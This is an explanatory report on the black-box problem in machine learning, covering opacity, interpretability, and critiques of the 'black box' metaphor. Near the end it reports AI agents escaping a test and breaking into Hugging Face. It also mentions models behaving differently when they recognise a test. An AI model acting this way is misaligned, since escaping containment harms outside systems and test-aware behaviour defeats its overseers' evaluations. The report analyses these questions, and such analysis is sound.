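# The black-box problem in machine learning, and whether opacity is what makes AI dangerous

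## Trained models and the origin of the term "black box"

The black-box problem in machine learning is the difficulty of saying why a computer model gives the output it does. People can see the model's inputs and outputs, and often every number inside it, but still cannot tell why a particular input led to a particular output. This lack of knowledge of how or why a system produces its outputs is usually called opacity. Opacity depends on the person, since an engineer may follow a calculation that a patient or a judge cannot. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that opacity is what makes the technology dangerous. Others blame the way institutions use statistical models, whether or not anyone can understand them.

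### From examples to a function

Programmers decide each rule in an ordinary program. A program that calculates income tax, for example, contains the tax bands because someone typed them in, and anyone who doubts a result can search the code for the line responsible.

In machine learning, a computer searches for a calculation that gives the right answers, instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Engineers collect examples paired with the answers they want, such as photographs with the name of the animal or loan files with a note of whether the borrower repaid. They choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which usually start at random values. They run the examples through the calculation and measure how far the outputs are from the right answers. This error measure is called the loss, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter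 Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines it by the discrepancy between a network's prediction and the true label. A procedure called gradient descent works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little that way. The computer repeats this process many times.

When training ends, the engineers keep the parameters fixed. The result is the model, a mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction, a text or an action. The engineers chose the examples, the form of the calculation and the error measure, but nobody wrote the function in the sense of choosing the value of each parameter.

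### A network with two neurons

The most important models today are neural networks, which are made of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule is to replace negative sums with zero, written max(0, z), where z is the sum.

A very small network can do the following task. There are two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this "exclusive or", or XOR. It is a standard teaching example because no weighted sum of the two inputs, with a cut-off, can do it. Two neurons, h1 and h2, are enough:

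h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

This network is easy to follow. The value of h1 is the number of inputs that are 1, and h2 is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice h2 from h1 gives an output y of 0 when both inputs are 1, the only case where h1 alone would give the wrong answer.

Training can find such numbers without anyone having that explanation in mind. Suppose every number above is already in place except the weight on h2 in the last line, which is −1 instead of −2. The network then gives the right output for three of the four possible inputs. When both inputs are 1, the output is 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, so the squared error is 1. Lowering the weight would lower the error at a rate of 2 per unit of weight. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent therefore moves the weight from −1 to −1.2, which reduces the output to 0.8 and the squared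 error to 0.64. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining distance, and after twenty steps the weight is about −1.99. This arithmetic never uses the rule "exactly one of the two". In practice gradient descent adjusts all the parameters at once, which makes the path harder to follow, but every step works the same way.

Now take a network with different numbers:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + 2·x2)

h2 = max(0, 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.5)

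y = 0.5·h1 − 4·h2

Each network has eight parameters, counting the zero constant in h1. The two networks produce the same outputs even though seven of the eight parameters differ.

| x1 | x2 | h1 and h2, original | h1 and h2, rescaled | y, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 4 and 0.5 | 0 |

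The agreement holds for every other input too, including fractions and negative numbers. Multiplying all the numbers going into a neuron by a positive factor c multiplies the neuron's value by c, and dividing the outgoing weight by c undoes the change. Here c is 2 for h1 and 0.5 for h2. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one freely chosen positive factor for each neuron in the hidden layer (the layer between input and output). The neurons can also be put in any order, so ten neurons have 3,628,800 arrangements that all compute the same function. A reader can therefore learn very little from a weight of −4 without looking at the numbers that feed into it.

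Training can also produce different functions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-neuron networks on this same task from random starting values. Gradient descent arrived at six distinct networks, in two families that compute different functions. This can happen because the task's four cases do not determine the output for other inputs. The formula y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) also gives the right answer in all four cases, but if both inputs are 0.5 it gives 0, where the original network gives 1.

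Theiss and colleagues also compared which inputs produce similar values in each network's hidden neurons, a pattern that neuroscientists and AI researchers often use as evidence of what a network computes. When a network had more neurons than it needed, this evidence could be misleading, because the patterns could be nearly unrelated in networks that computed exactly the same function and very similar in networks that computed different functions. The pattern can still be useful evidence, since they also prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the version of a function with the smallest parameters leaves only one possible pattern, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. But the proofs concern networks with one hidden layer, and someone who interprets a network's neurons has to know whether the network meets those conditions.

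### A score that a person can read

Doctors use very different models. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a complete screening test for obstructive sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 if the index is at least 40. Female patients have 6 points subtracted. The test is positive if the total is above 1.

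A reader can work out exactly how the test behaves from these numbers in a few minutes. A man screens positive if he meets at least one of three conditions: being 60 or over, having high blood pressure, or having a body mass index of 30 or more. A woman must meet at least two, and for her the body mass index threshold is 40. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and screens positive, and she can see that without the high blood pressure she would have scored −2. She can also see that 6 points are taken off for being a woman and question whether that is reasonable, though she can't settle that from the score alone.

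Researchers call a model of this kind interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Interpretable models can be written by hand or trained, as neural networks are. Doctors put together some scores by hand, including CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It gives 1 point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) presents a method that learns such scores from data, with the stated aim of sparing doctors the work of building them by hand. The scores are readable because they have few numbers and each has a fixed meaning: high blood pressure adds the same number of points whatever else is true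 of the patient.

### Billions of parameters

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train on a huge amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The model can write an answer, an essay or a computer program by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. Such models have billions of numerical parameters or more. A person reading one parameter per second without stopping would need over thirty years to read the first billion, and the numbers alone wouldn't explain how the model works.

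A network of this size is awkward to read for all the same reasons as the two-neuron network. Zhao and colleagues show that transformers, the design behind most language models, also allow many different parameter settings for the same outputs. The neurons in a larger network can also be harder to describe. In the two-neuron network, h1 was a count and h2 indicated that both inputs were 1. But the AI company Anthropic describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones.

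Anthropic says its researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron does simple arithmetic, but not why those operations result in the behaviour they see. They can inspect all of the arithmetic, but they lack a description, shorter than the full calculation, from which they could work out what the model will do and why.

### Sealed boxes and successful machines

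The term "black box" is older than trained models, and it first had a simpler meaning. Engineers working on radar during the Second World War put amplifiers, receivers and filters into closed cases, some of them black, and connected them without thinking about what was inside. The historian Petrick recounts in *Building the Black Box* how the idea passed in the 1950s and 1960s from electronic engineers to cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in both machines and living things.

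The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the black box a chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In it, an engineer receives a sealed box with terminals for input and output, applies any voltages or shocks they like to the input, and deduces what they can about the contents from the output. Ashby mentions a real case in which someone had to decide, without opening a defective secret bomb-sight, whether to return it for repair or scrap it. The engineer's evidence is a record of the input and output at each moment, and Ashby's central point is that nobody can learn more about the box than that record contains.

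Different mechanisms can produce the same list. Ashby describes two machines, one with a spring and a heavy wheel turning in a trough of liquid, the other an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. With the right settings, any sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of readings on both, so if the middle parts are hidden, no number of tests can tell the machines apart. Likewise, a tester with access only to inputs and outputs could never tell which of the two XOR networks above they had.

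Ashby's engineer could at least hope to open the box. Developers can look inside a neural network from the start, but they still call it a black box because nobody can make sense of what is there. The term's meaning has shifted from something hidden to something not understood. It also has other uses, such as the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's application of it to companies that keep their methods secret.

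The sociologist Bruno Latour gave the term another meaning. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) starts with the cyberneticians, who draw a box in place of any machine too complicated to describe and consider only its input and output. His example is a programmer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris who, in 1985, switches on a computer to display the double helix of DNA. Both the computer and the helix are black boxes to him. In 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick could not tell whether the molecule had two strands or three, and in 1980 a team in Massachusetts was still struggling to get the prototype of that computer to run. By 1985 these questions had been settled, and the programmer had no reason to look up either subject, though he could have done so in a book on his shelf.

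In *Pandora's Hope* (1999) Latour calls this process "blackboxing" and concludes, oddly, that "the more science and technology succeed, the more opaque and obscure they become". The audience at a lecture doesn't notice the overhead projector until it breaks down. Then repairmen gather round it, and the audience remembers that it has a lens and a bulb, and that people have to keep it working. This kind of opacity does not depend on difficult mathematics. The sleep apnea score could become a black box in Latour's sense in any clinic where a computer adds up the points and the staff look only at the result.

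### The model and what surrounds it

*Pandora's Hope* states that "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly." An aircraft stays on the ground without pilots, fuel, airports and ticket counters. A trained model similarly depends on people and equipment to operate, and discussions of AI often go wrong because people use one word for several things.

Suppose a benefits office wants to find claimants it has overpaid. In the training procedure, engineers choose past cases and an error measure, then run gradient descent until they are satisfied. The model is the resulting function, which turns a claimant's file into a number, say 0.83. The system is the model together with the software that fetches the file, compares the number with a cut-off of perhaps 0.7, and adds the claimant's name to a list if the number is higher. The institution is the office, with its staff, rules and budget. Its officials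 decide whether to telephone a listed claimant or stop payments immediately, who checks the file first, and where the claimant can complain. Even a perfect explanation of the model would explain only how it produced the 0.83, not the choice of cut-off or the officials' decisions.

A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes part of an agent when engineers add software that treats some of the text as commands, for instance to search the web, run a program or send an email, and feeds the results back to the model so that it can produce the next command. What an agent can do depends on both the model and the permissions people have given the software. A payment order that a model writes in a chat window has no effect, but the same text can transfer money if the model is part of an agent with access to a bank account.

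## What is hidden, from whom, and how that differs from danger

A claimant who calls a benefits decision opaque may mean that the office won't reveal its cut-off, that the letter uses statistics they can't follow, or that nobody can explain why the model gave them a score of 0.83. Publishing the cut-off would resolve the first complaint, but it wouldn't explain the score. The remedy therefore depends on what is hidden and from whom.

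### A definition that includes a person and a time

Many philosophers use a definition of opacity that comes from the study of computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are, roughly, the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief, and they vary with the process and the person. One mathematician may count a step as part of the justification for a theorem, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

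A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all its relevant elements. Humphreys thinks most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce or understand. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that the obstacle is size rather than speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a person can go through it afterwards, whereas checking every step of some programs would take longer than a human lifetime. Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog, describes a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the effort of following the steps. On that view, people often don't know how an output was produced simply because finding out isn't worth the effort.

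The definition doesn't say which elements are relevant, and the answer matters a great deal for neural networks. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a mountain of computer tape but no way to recognise temperature or turbulence in it. The owner would know all the relevant elements if these were only the movements of the molecules, but not if they included temperature. A developer who has every weight of a large network is in much the same position.

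Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, favours a version of the definition in which the missing elements are the steps of a justification. Müller argues that someone who asks why a bank's computer refused them a credit card wants reasons that would justify the refusal, and that a complete record of the arithmetic would give them only its causes.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scores. First, companies and governments keep their methods secret. Second, many people lack the technical training to understand a method even when they can see it. Third, machine learning on a useful scale produces calculations so unlike human reasoning that even trained readers with full access can't make sense of them. This report uses "complexity opacity" for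 the third source, meaning the opacity that remains when every parameter is open to inspection. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself. Complexity opacity is, however, close to what Humphreys had in mind.

The division is useful because the best way to make a system transparent varies, as *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) suggests. A law that forces companies to disclose their methods counters secrecy, and a course in statistics helps people who lack training, but neither makes a billion published weights easier to understand.

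Müller sorts opacity by who is ignorant. It is "shallow" when the bank could find out why its system refused the credit card but tells the applicant only that the system has decided. It is "standard" when the bank's own experts don't know either. "Deep" opacity, which no expert could remove, concerns data more than models. For example, nobody can guarantee that a table of medical records is anonymous, even if every entry is easy to read, because someone may later combine it with other records or invent a better method of analysis.

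Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make the stronger claim that large networks are opaque in principle as well as in practice, so that no user or developer may be in a position to understand them. One reason they give for opacity in principle is that people may not yet know the underlying mathematics. But research could change that, and researchers can already interpret parts of some large networks.

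### Knowing every step without knowing why

Creel distinguishes between knowing the algorithm (the high-level rules that turn input into output), knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened on a particular run, with particular data on a particular machine. People can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists who knew exactly which function they wanted to calculate used two standard software packages and discovered coding errors only when they compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics and corrupt its data even if the algorithm and code are faultless.

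In a neural network, the algorithm is hidden. Given the weights and an image, a person could trace a smaller network's response neuron by neuron and predict its output. They still wouldn't know why it classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. By Creel's standard, they would have followed a calculation without learning which rules it embodies.

Some faults don't show up in the algorithm or the code. Creel's example is a score that courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. If the score counts earlier arrests, and police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, the score will be biased against that group. A defendant could read every line of the program without discovering the bias, because it comes from how the police collected the data.

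The philosopher Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a neural network changes in response to its training data and not knowing what it has learned from the data. Suppose engineers train a network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. They may understand the training procedure very well and still not know whether the network relies on the animal's shape or on the grass and sand behind it. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses this distinction to argue that many explanation methods make the computation more visible but leave it largely unclear what the network learned.

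Even when people know what a model has learned, they may not see why it should count. Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish inscrutable models, which are too complicated to follow, from non-intuitive ones, whose rules make no apparent sense. An insurer could charge drivers more if their email address contains a number. Anyone can follow that rule, but it is hard to say what email addresses have to do with driving. A person who learns a model's rule may therefore still ask what justifies it.

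Training itself is also poorly understood, even by the people who run it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that lack of access cannot be the reason, because developers have the algorithm, the data and the code. They blame features that training shares with complex systems in nature:

- **Starting weights.** The result depends on how engineers draw the random starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network trained successfully with one method of drawing them and failed with another.
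- **Feedback.** Each change to a weight depends on the gradient, which can depend on all the other weights, and the change then alters the gradient for the next step.
- **Training data.** In another experiment, a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, reversed the model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing the features that cause it would fundamentally change how these systems learn. Their argument is stronger for the training process than for the finished model. We can see how the two-neuron XOR network works without knowing how gradient descent found its weights. Not understanding training matters more to a developer who wants to predict what the next training run will produce.

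### Are neural networks "white boxes"?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in the essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) that neural networks are white boxes, because their developers can observe and modify everything in them, while human brains are black boxes. With the same access to a brain, they wrote, people could calculate exactly which changes to its connections would produce a desired change in behaviour. Parents don't have that access, so they have to influence children from outside, with role models, rewards and punishments.

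The AI safety researcher Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that there is "a huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. He considers access to the weights a reason for hope, but thinks the slow pace of research on understanding them undermines that hope. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* similarly argues that, for software in general, being able to inspect all of a program helps little in practice if the program is complicated enough.

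Pope replied in a comment on Soares's post that Soares had misunderstood the term. The essay used "white box" to mean that developers can use a model's weights to steer its behaviour, which is more effective than steering it from outside, even if they have no idea how the model works internally.

Gradient descent can correct a faulty weight without anyone understanding the network, as in the XOR example, but it corrects only errors that show up on the training examples. A developer who tests an XOR network only on the four training cases, and can't read its weights, won't know what it does with any other input.

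In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes suggested that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box" and agree on two facts instead. First, if a language model reliably answers "apple" rather than "banana", a satisfying explanation might take decades of work, whereas the designers of an aircraft that tends to pitch left in thin air could probably explain the fault quickly. Second, developers can view every weight in a language model and run gradient descent on it, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic about AI than Pope and Belrose, thinks neither fact alone justifies optimism or pessimism.

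### Five hard cases

A company could score applicants using a secret points system only ten lines long. The system would be opaque to every applicant, even a professor of statistics, but the company could end that opacity by publishing a single page. In Humphreys' terms, the system would be opaque but not essentially opaque.

The billions of weights in a published network are not secret, but the network can still be opaque. Whether it is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. It is if every multiplication counts, because no human could know them all. If people need only a shorter description of what the network has learned, it may be opaque now and understandable later.

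A tax code is also public and too long for most people to know in full, but an accountant can explain one person's bill using only the few provisions that apply. Neural networks rarely allow this, because a weight means little without the numbers that feed into it. Length alone doesn't produce complexity opacity, though a tax code could come closer to it if legislators kept adding exceptions. Creel describes how programmers do something similar to climate models, adding local fixes that make the program run but have no theoretical basis, until it becomes hard to say which rules the whole model follows.

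The human brain is harder to inspect than any of these. People still work together, although, as Crooked Timber observes, minds are often opaque to each other and even to themselves. They can ask a colleague for reasons, and whether it is fair to expect more from a machine is a separate dispute. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* adds that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and sometimes get it overturned. This depends on procedures for appeal and doesn't require inspecting the judge's brain.

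An old-fashioned chess engine is a program that a competent programmer can read. It tries sequences of moves to a certain depth, gives points to each final position, and chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ahead two moves by each player means checking some 810,000 sequences. The programmer understands the method completely but usually has to run the program to find out its next move. Read strictly, Humphreys' definition makes even this engine opaque, since nobody knows all 810,000 sequences. Few people would complain about that, because the program can display the sequence that decided its choice, and for most purposes that is explanation enough. (Many modern engines use a neural network to give the points, which brings complexity opacity back.)

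### Opacity, unpredictability and lack of control

Opacity, unpredictability and lack of control can occur separately, though people often assume that an opaque system has all three problems. A post office might use a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. Nobody could say how the network recognises a 7, but staff would know its error rate from millions of letters and could switch it off, so it would be predictable and under control for the post office's purposes.

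A process can also be unpredictable when everyone understands it. Stein and Raidl give the example of the logistic map, a formula that biologists use to model how the size of a population in one generation affects the next. In one version, each new value is

x(next) = 4 · x · (1 − x)

Starting from 0.51, the first two results are 0.9996 and about 0.0016. Starting from 0.52, they are 0.9984 and about 0.0064. After ten steps, the values are about 0.53 and 0.996. Someone who knows the whole rule but can measure the starting value only to the nearest hundredth can't forecast the tenth result. They still control the calculation, because they can stop it whenever they like.

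A landmine is an example of lack of control without opacity. Its mechanism is simple enough for an engineer to understand fully, and it predictably explodes when someone heavy enough steps on it. It is still extremely dangerous, because the soldiers who laid it can't stop it from exploding when a child walks across the field years later.

Wood and Rebera use an example to show that human control can change how dangerous a system is even when its opacity stays the same. Security services use an opaque system to identify possible threats, and it wrongly flags an unarmed person. If the system only makes recommendations, an officer can check the video, see that the person has no weapon and do nothing. If the same system is part of an autonomous weapon, the weapon may fire before anyone can intervene. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that human control can still fail, because the person in charge may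 react too slowly or trust the machine too much.

### Three factors in expected harm

How dangerous a system is depends on how likely a fault is, how likely people are to miss it, and how much damage it does if they miss it. The fault may be in the model, in the software around it or in the instructions that officials follow. For one kind of fault, the expected harm is

chance of a fault × chance that nobody catches it in time × damage if nobody does

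Suppose two benefits offices each process 100,000 files a year, and every error that staff miss costs a claimant £2,000. One office uses a neural network that nobody can read. The network gets 1% of files wrong, but staff check its results and catch 90% of the errors, so the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.1 × £2,000 = £2 per file, or £200,000 a year. The other office uses a points score that anyone can read. The score gets 3% of files wrong, and nobody checks the results before payments stop, so the expected harm is 0.03 × £2,000 = £60 per file, or £6 million a year, which is thirty times as much as at the first office.

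Opacity can still make each factor worse. Engineers who can't read a model may leave in a fault they would otherwise have removed, reviewers who see a score without reasons have less to check, and damage may continue longer while developers look for the cause. The way an organisation adopts a model also matters. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that language models will displace steps that people could follow, as organisations redesign their procedures around them. A fault that a clerk used to notice during those steps might then go unseen, even if the model makes no more mistakes than the clerk did.

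The three numbers can be hard to estimate. Errors that affect people who rarely appeal are easier to miss than the average error. A system that behaves well only when someone is testing it will look safer than it is. For a disaster that has never happened, the estimate may rest on a very small probability that nobody has been able to measure.

A simpler test for a harm that has already happened is to ask whether it would have happened if everyone concerned had fully understood the model. Suppose officials set a low cut-off to save money, knowing that many of the claimants it flagged owed nothing. The harm would have happened anyway, so opacity didn't cause it. But suppose a hospital relies for years on a network that seems to detect a disease but actually responds to the make of the scanner. If the doctors had understood this, they would probably have stopped using the network.

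Even in the hospital case, the failure to run a trial with a different scanner was a cause alongside opacity, since a trial could have exposed the fault without anyone reading the model's weights. The answer can also depend on what "fully understood" includes. Someone could know every rule in the court's risk score and not know that police arrest one group more often for the same crimes. Understanding may not be enough to prevent harm, since a claimant who can prove that a score is wrong still needs an official with the power to change the decision. The question works only for harms that have already occurred, so people have to estimate the three factors to judge an accident that hasn't happened yet.

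## How critics and alarmed writers use the black box

Writers have used "black box" in public arguments about AI to make two complaints. Critics of business and government applied the phrase to scoring systems that companies keep secret, and wanted laws to open or restrict those systems. Alarmed writers applied it to neural networks that even their builders can't explain, and feared losing control of the technology. Several scholars have since objected to the phrase because they think it makes ordinary statistics look like a mysterious power that nobody has to answer for.

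### Secret scoring as power

In *The Black Box Society*, Pasquale (2015) uses the term to mean both an opaque system and an aircraft's recording device. Pasquale argues that Americans live with both, since companies record their reading, purchases and searches, then use secret methods to turn the records into scores. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, but the borrower never finds out exactly how the company calculated the score. Pasquale compares this to a one-way mirror, which gives power to those who can watch others without being watched.

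He defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", meaning that someone could do something about it. In his account, people create it by locking information away, imposing legal duties of silence, or answering an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. He thinks secrecy matters more than complexity at technology companies, because Google's engineers at least work on their own company's copies of the internet.

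Pasquale also shows that the case for regulating markets can depend on where people think opacity comes from. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, called the forces that drive modern markets "unredeemably opaque" and said that no regulator can get more than a glimpse of how even simple financial systems work. If that is true, Pasquale writes, leaving markets alone would seem to be the only reasonable policy. But if financiers make their dealings hard to follow in order to escape regulation, the case for that policy looks much weaker.

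Pasquale doesn't think disclosure is enough. When governments made financial firms reveal more, the firms responded with more complicated transactions. He suggests that transactions too complex to explain to outsiders may be "too complex to be allowed to exist".

Rubel (2016), in a review of Pasquale's *The Black Box Society*, asks what the metaphor adds. A secret score for job applicants matters partly because wages are stagnant and workers have little bargaining power, and a secret search ranking matters partly because Google dominates the market. Many of Pasquale's remedies, such as limits on the information employers may use in hiring, would work even if nobody learned how the scores were calculated. Rubel also separates two reasons for wanting openness. One is that people might use the information to get better treatment, a prediction that could turn out to be false. The other is that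 respect for people might rule out governing their lives by secret algorithms, in which case they should have the information even if it never helps them.

### Opacity, scale and damage

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil was writing her own book when Pasquale's appeared. She explained on her blog, in *The Black Box Society by Frank Pasquale* (mathbabe, 2015), that his book was about secrecy as a means of power, while hers was about the models. She used her title, *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), as a name for mathematical models that combine opacity, scale and damage. A model must have all three, so a secret model that sorts holiday photographs doesn't qualify, because it does no damage.

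Leadership Library's *Weapons of Math Destruction* reproduces a passage in which scale turns these models "from local nuisances into tsunami forces". Suppose ten employers each use a test that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the tests are unrelated, a good applicant's chance of failing all ten is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten employers buy the same test, and it always gives the same applicant the same result, one good applicant in twenty can't get a job at any of them.

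O'Neil contrasts harmful models with the ones that baseball teams use. She considers baseball models fair partly because they are transparent, since everyone can see the home runs and strikeouts. She also trusts them because they mostly use data about the game itself, rather than stand-ins such as a loan applicant's postcode, and because statisticians can use twelve or thirteen new games a day to see where their predictions were wrong. She describes a model that scored schoolteachers in Washington, D.C. as mysterious and apparently reliant on a handful of test results. Publishing that model would make it less mysterious but wouldn't improve its data. Officials have done serious damage with rules simple enough to print, as in several scandals over benefits and exam grades, so opacity can make harm worse but isn't necessary for it.

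### Machines that their makers can't explain

*The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (Knight, 2017) begins with an experimental car that the chip maker Nvidia tested on roads in New Jersey. Its neural network learned to drive by watching a person, without instructions from engineers, and sent commands straight to the steering wheel and brakes. Knight writes that if the car hit a tree one day, even its designers might struggle to find out why. He also describes Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained on data from about 700,000 people. It was surprisingly good at predicting schizophrenia, which doctors find very difficult to do, but Joel Dudley, who led the team, said, "We can build these models, but we don't know how they work."

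Knight's complaint differs from Pasquale's. Knight thinks that anyone with access to the older models used in lending and parole decisions could understand how they work, but that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is a "particularly dark black box", and access alone isn't enough to understand it. He concludes that deep learning shouldn't transform medicine and other industries until its makers understand it better and it is more accountable to its users.

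The article is less gloomy than its title. Knight also describes systems that highlight the words or parts of an image behind a decision, and a Google project that ran an image-recognition network in reverse to see what it had learned. The network's pictures of dumbbells included a human arm holding them, apparently because it had learned that the arm was part of the object.

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger took up the subject after hearing a talk about a program that would soon challenge champions at the board game Go. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic, Kissinger (2018) wondered whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them". He feared that AI might achieve the goals people set but be unable to explain its conclusions, and that people who merely accepted the results would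 lose their own ability to think. Hui (2019) notes in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* that Kissinger's proposed response was to look for a new philosophy.

The comparison with the Incas is weaker than it sounds. The Spanish brought smallpox, horses and steel weapons, and understanding Spanish culture perfectly would not have protected anyone from smallpox.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They described a race to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". That phrase combines opacity, unpredictability and lack of control, which can occur separately.

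Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, reports on a talk that the physicist Barak Shoshany gave at a university in November. Shoshany asked the audience who fully understands how modern AI works, and offered choices that included mathematicians, employees of the big laboratories and two famous researchers. The answer was "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" Shoshany described models as "grown", a word that the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use. He argued that tests can't guarantee that a model has the right goals, especially if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. He also cited an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident shows a failure of control, but showing that opacity caused it would take further evidence.

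Henry agrees that nobody fully understands these models. Like Pope and Belrose, though, he objects to calling them black boxes, because anyone with the weights can look inside. He points out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, goes further: "we know exactly how deep learning works. It's not a black box." This is true of the general procedure, but Dudley's team knew the procedure too and still couldn't say how Deep Patient predicted schizophrenia.

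### The steam engine and "black box rhetoric"

Pasquinelli and Joler (2021), in *The Nooscope Manifested*, object to the phrase "black box" on political grounds. They accept that the black box effect is "an actual issue" in deep neural networks but consider it normal for any experimental machine at an early stage. Engineers had working steam engines before anyone discovered the laws of thermodynamics that explain them. "The actual problem is the black box rhetoric", they write, and they link it to conspiracy theories in which AI is an occult power that nobody can study, know or control politically.

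These critics prefer to describe a model as an instrument like a telescope, which magnifies some things and distorts others, and to ask who made it and from what. ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, takes up about 150 gigabytes. Inception v3, a network that Google trained on it, takes up 92 megabytes, or about one part in 1,600, so the network can't preserve everything in the pictures. Workers who earned a few cents per task labelled the pictures, and the categories for photographs of people included "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person". Researchers could discover all this without interpreting the network's neurons.

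The steam engine is a good counterexample to Knight's claim that people have never before built machines that work in ways their creators don't understand, but it is a weaker answer to worries about neural networks. Although early steam engineers lacked a theory of heat, they could say what the boiler, piston and valves were each for. Machine learning researchers lack a full theory of why training works so well, and they often can't say what the parts of a trained model do either.

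Opacity can also be normal and still dangerous. Steam boiler explosions killed many people in the nineteenth century, and governments responded with inspections and pressure limits. This supports Pasquinelli and Joler's political point, because it shows that people can regulate a machine while scientists are still working out the theory.

Their essay gives conflicting signals about how long the opacity will last. They call it an early stage, which suggests it will pass, but in a footnote they call full interpretability of machine learning models a myth. They also contrast climate models, which scientists and increasingly other people test and debate, with machine learning models, which "are opaque and inaccessible to community debate". Perhaps they mean only that companies keep the models closed, which a law could change. But then rhetoric isn't the only actual problem, since a closed model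 would stay closed even if everyone stopped calling it a black box.

Alarmed writers don't always treat AI as beyond political control, either. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree to a pause.

Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, think the black-box metaphor rests on what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. Ryle imagined a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university. Longo and Kudina argue that people who want to open the black box make a similar mistake by looking inside the algorithm for its political meaning, which arises as people interpret, judge and contest what it does. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have developed tactics for exploiting surge pricing without seeing Uber's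 algorithm.

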